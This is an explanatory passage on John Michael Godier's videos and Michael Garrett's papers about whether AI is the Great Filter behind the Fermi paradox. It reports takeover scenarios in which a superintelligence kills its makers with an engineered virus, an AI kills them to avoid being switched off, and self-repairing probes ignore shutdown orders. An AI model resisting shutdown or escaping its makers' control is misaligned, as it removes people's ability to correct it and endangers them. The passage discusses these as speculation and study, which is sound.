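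He also followed Tabby's Star closely when its irregular dimming raised the possibility of a huge alien structure. Astronomers now attribute much of the dimming to dust, which blocks more blue light than red, whereas a solid structure would block all colours equally. Godier called the episode a "dry run" for a real discovery, because the public had found the idea of aliens interesting without panicking.

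Godier was less cautious about a study of apparent orbiting objects on photographic plates taken before the first satellite launch. He said that independent papers had strengthened the finding and that people should keep an eye on it. He did not mention that flaws in a plate can also look like points of light.

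## Godier on AI and transhumanism as possible Great Filters

Godier has explored whether advanced technology could be the Great Filter in at least two video essays, without adopting the idea. The later one, *Is Transhumanism the Great Filter?*, came out in June 2026. A month earlier he had told Paul Gilster that intelligence is very rare, which would explain the lack of alien signals without involving AI. His novel *Supermind* also leaves the question open, as Greg and Joel argue about a danger that neither can prove or rule out.

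### Four possible futures

Transhumanism is the use of technology to change human bodies and minds beyond their natural limits. In the June 2026 video, Godier considers four futures:

- AI becomes ever more capable, takes over people's jobs and develops into a general intelligence that nobody fully understands.
- People merge with machines.
- The whole world rejects such technology.
- Humanity engineers itself into several separate species.

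A Great Filter has to silence almost every civilisation that reaches it, including those that foresee it. Job losses would not do that, because a society with few human workers could still run transmitters and launch spacecraft. An intelligence that nobody understands is more dangerous, because its makers could not predict what it would do or be sure of correcting it.

People who merged with machines might find space easier to explore, because machines tolerate radiation and long journeys better than bodies do. But a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, might have little reason to merge with people. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester, says he thinks it would gain very little, because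 living bodies need complex maintenance, have limited processing power and decline quickly in harsh places.

A worldwide rejection of AI would have to last as long as the civilisation did. Garrett doubts that even regulation would work, because some countries would bend the rules for an advantage and AI research is too scattered to police. A civilisation that gave up AI might also still be detectable. Humans were broadcasting radio and sending probes out of the solar system long before they had capable AI.

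Splitting humanity into separate species could lead to war between them, perhaps worse than any war between nations, if they no longer saw each other as kin. The split would be a Great Filter only if none of the species survived to explore space. It could even help, since a species designed for low gravity or very long voyages might settle other worlds more easily than we can.

Of the four futures, AI that nobody understands is the most plausible filter, because the other three usually leave someone alive who could still build a radio telescope.

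### The singularity video

Godier's earlier video is about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. It probably dates from September 2022. The science fiction site SFcrowsnest features it, without a date, in *Does an inevitable A.I. Singularity explain the Fermi Paradox?*. The Lifeboat Foundation (2022), a group concerned with threats to human survival, posted a video called "Fermi Paradox: The Singularity and Dormant Civilizations" on 13 September 2022. The two descriptions are nearly identical, though the Lifeboat entry doesn't name Godier.

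SFcrowsnest describes the video only in its first sentence, as a look at what a singularity would mean for astrobiology and the Fermi paradox. The rest is the site's own commentary, which suggests that civilisations pass through a singularity, leave their bodies behind and live on as digital beings, leaving no trace. Readers could easily take this for Godier's conclusion. They could also take the word "inevitable" in the headline for his view, but the description on Lifeboat leaves open whether a singularity will happen.

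AI could explain the silence if it destroys the civilisation that made it, or if that civilisation becomes digital and stops being visible to us. The word "dormant" in the Lifeboat title suggests that Godier considered at least some civilisations that survive.

Others have developed the idea of civilisations that survive unseen. Under the transcension hypothesis, civilisations older than ours have turned into something that ordinary SETI methods would not detect. John Smart, who proposed it, expects civilisations to turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computing. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* connects the hypothesis with the singularity. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes another proposal, that these civilisations are asleep. A digital civilisation might wait for the universe to cool because computing would then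 use less energy. Critics dispute the physics and point out how much such a civilisation would give up by waiting.

"Without a trace" is too strong. Digital beings would still need computers, and if these used most of a star's light, infrared telescopes should pick up the waste heat. Only a small, efficient civilisation would be very hard to find.

### Garrett's 200-year limit

The closest scholarly version of the idea that AI destroys its makers is Garrett's 2024 paper in *Acta Astronautica*. He assumes that other civilisations arise in our galaxy and that they all develop AI early in their technological history. He describes two dangers. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups use it as a weapon, and it makes decisions so quickly that a conflict escalates into nuclear war. Later, a superintelligence no longer needs living beings, regards them as a waste of energy and space, and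 kills them, for example with an engineered virus.

A civilisation with settlements on several planets could survive either disaster. It could also test advanced AI on one world without risking the others. But Garrett expects superintelligence within decades, while self-sustaining settlements may take centuries because spaceflight faces limits on energy and materials that software mostly avoids. He concludes that civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years after they become detectable.

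The AI industry may narrow this gap. According to Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, SpaceX unveiled a satellite in June 2026 that would work as a data centre in orbit, and planned to seek permission for up to a million of them. These satellites would still depend on factories and launch sites on Earth, so they would not give people anywhere else to live.

Garrett uses this lifetime as L, the last factor in the Drake equation. If a civilisation arose in the galaxy every ten years and lasted 200 years, about 20 would exist at once. Garrett's own rate is ten times lower, at one new civilisation per century, which leaves only one or two at a time. He gets this rate by multiplying 0.1 for the astronomical factors by 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology. He calls the second 0.1 highly optimistic, and says biologists prefer values many orders of magnitude smaller.

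| Version | New civilisations per year | Years detectable | Number at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.1 | 200 | 20 |
| Garrett's 2024 paper | 0.01 | 100 to 200 | 1 to 2 |
| Garrett's article for the public | 0.01 | under 100 | under 1 |

In his article for The Conversation, Garrett counts from 1960, when humans could first exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, his estimate for superintelligence. At his rate, those 80 years give 0.8 civilisations, although he writes of "a handful".

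Civilisations that lasted only about 200 years would be unable to converse with each other. If 20 of them were scattered across a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, each one's nearest neighbour would typically be about 10,000 light years away, so a message would take about 50 times its senders' lifespan to arrive.

But short lifespans alone would not explain why we hear nothing, because signals keep travelling after their senders die. Transmissions from about 20 civilisations would be passing Earth at any moment, nearly all of those civilisations extinct. Garrett adds that stray radio signals as weak as ours are hard to detect even from nearby stars, and that large radio telescopes see only a tiny part of the sky at once. Both points are sound, but they would also apply if civilisations lasted much longer, so the silence is only weak evidence that AI kills them.

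### Would a surviving AI be visible?

The main objection is that AI might destroy its makers and then spread through the galaxy itself. Gilster raised it in Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), noting that the 200-year limit may apply to biological civilisations but not to the machines that replace them. A machine culture that explored other star systems should leave signs we could find. One of his readers thought it illogical that Garrett expects AI to help with space exploration but never to explore space itself.

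The objection is stronger if machines usually outlast their makers. Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* suggests that human intelligence may be only a brief phase before machines take over. In that case, the machines would have far more time to spread than the species that built them.

Garrett accepts much of this. He says that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. Since we see no civilisation that spans many stars, he infers that something stops machine civilisations too, and he expects AI disasters to destroy both the makers and the machines. Nuclear war could do that while AI still depended on people to run its power stations. But the engineered virus, his second danger, would kill the makers and leave the superintelligence unharmed, which is the case Gilster describes.

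This problem for Garrett's argument grows with the number of civilisations. At one civilisation per century, the galaxy would have produced about 100 million over 10 billion years. If only one in a million left behind an AI that could travel, 100 such machines would have had a chance to spread.

A surviving AI might not want to expand. Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested that machines might not inherit the drive to expand that evolution gives living things. A LessWrong discussion, *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, counters that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers is unlikely to be completely uninterested in expansion afterwards. It concludes that either the AI and its makers both die or humans are the first in the galaxy to get this far. But an AI might kill its makers only to stop anyone from switching it off, and then never try to settle other stars.

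Ivliev thinks that even a peaceful, rational AI would send out probes. Sergey Popov had argued in 2026 that rational machines would reject galactic expansion because the usual motives for it are prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about empires but says that a civilisation would still want backups, in case something destroyed its home. He expresses this as:

pV > c

Here p is the chance of such a disaster per billion years, V is the value the civilisation places on its survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the backups. He estimates that c is tiny. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about the energy that sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years.

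The formula leaves out the risk that a backup becomes a rival. Ivliev suggests strict limits on how probes copy themselves and a way for the home civilisation to shut them down. But an order to a probe 100 light years away would take a century to arrive, and a machine that could repair and reprogram itself might not obey. A cautious AI could reasonably decide not to build any probes, but that would explain the silence only if every AI decided the same.

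The best reply is that surviving machines do spread but we cannot see them. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, supplies half of it. Here he no longer needs civilisations to die young. They may be common and last for ages, but their technology improves so quickly that we can detect it only briefly. His formula for the length of that period is:

τd = (1/α) × ln(Kmax/Kmin)

- τd is the number of years for which we could detect the civilisation.
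- α is the rate at which its technology improves.
- Kmin is the level at which its signals become strong enough for us to detect.
- Kmax is the level at which it moves on to technology we cannot detect.

Garrett assumes that technology improves a millionfold between the two levels. That takes about 20 doublings, so the detectable period is 20 times the doubling time. A civilisation stays visible for 2,000 years if its technology doubles every 100 years, but for only 100 years if it doubles every five. If AI cut the doubling time to one year, the period would be 20 years. At Garrett's rate of one civilisation per century, we could expect to detect 0.2 civilisations at a time, fewer than if AI had killed each one after 200 years.

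Radio searches therefore can't show whether AI destroys civilisations or makes them undetectable. Garrett also assumes in his formula that better technology eventually becomes undetectable, which is doubtful for anything that uses a lot of energy. He allows for this by recommending searches for waste heat from huge structures, and he notes that an automatic beacon could keep transmitting for thousands of years after its builders had moved on.

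Ivliev adds to this reply that the probes he expects would be small, use little power and lie dormant for long periods, so a galaxy full of them could look empty to our telescopes. He does not think this happened, however. He finds it simpler to suppose that no civilisation close enough to reach us ever built a space industry that AI could run by itself. He proposes searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits in the solar system, where an old probe could survive for a very long time. Finding one would show that another civilisation's machines had outlasted the dangers Garrett describes.

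Godier touched on both sides of the objection in his conversation with Gilster, though the description of his singularity video doesn't mention it. His scenario of probes that knock civilisations back to the Stone Age before their AI can leave home makes sense only if AI would otherwise spread. His remark that efficient civilisations would be hard to detect is close to Garrett's reply. He offered both ideas only as possibilities.
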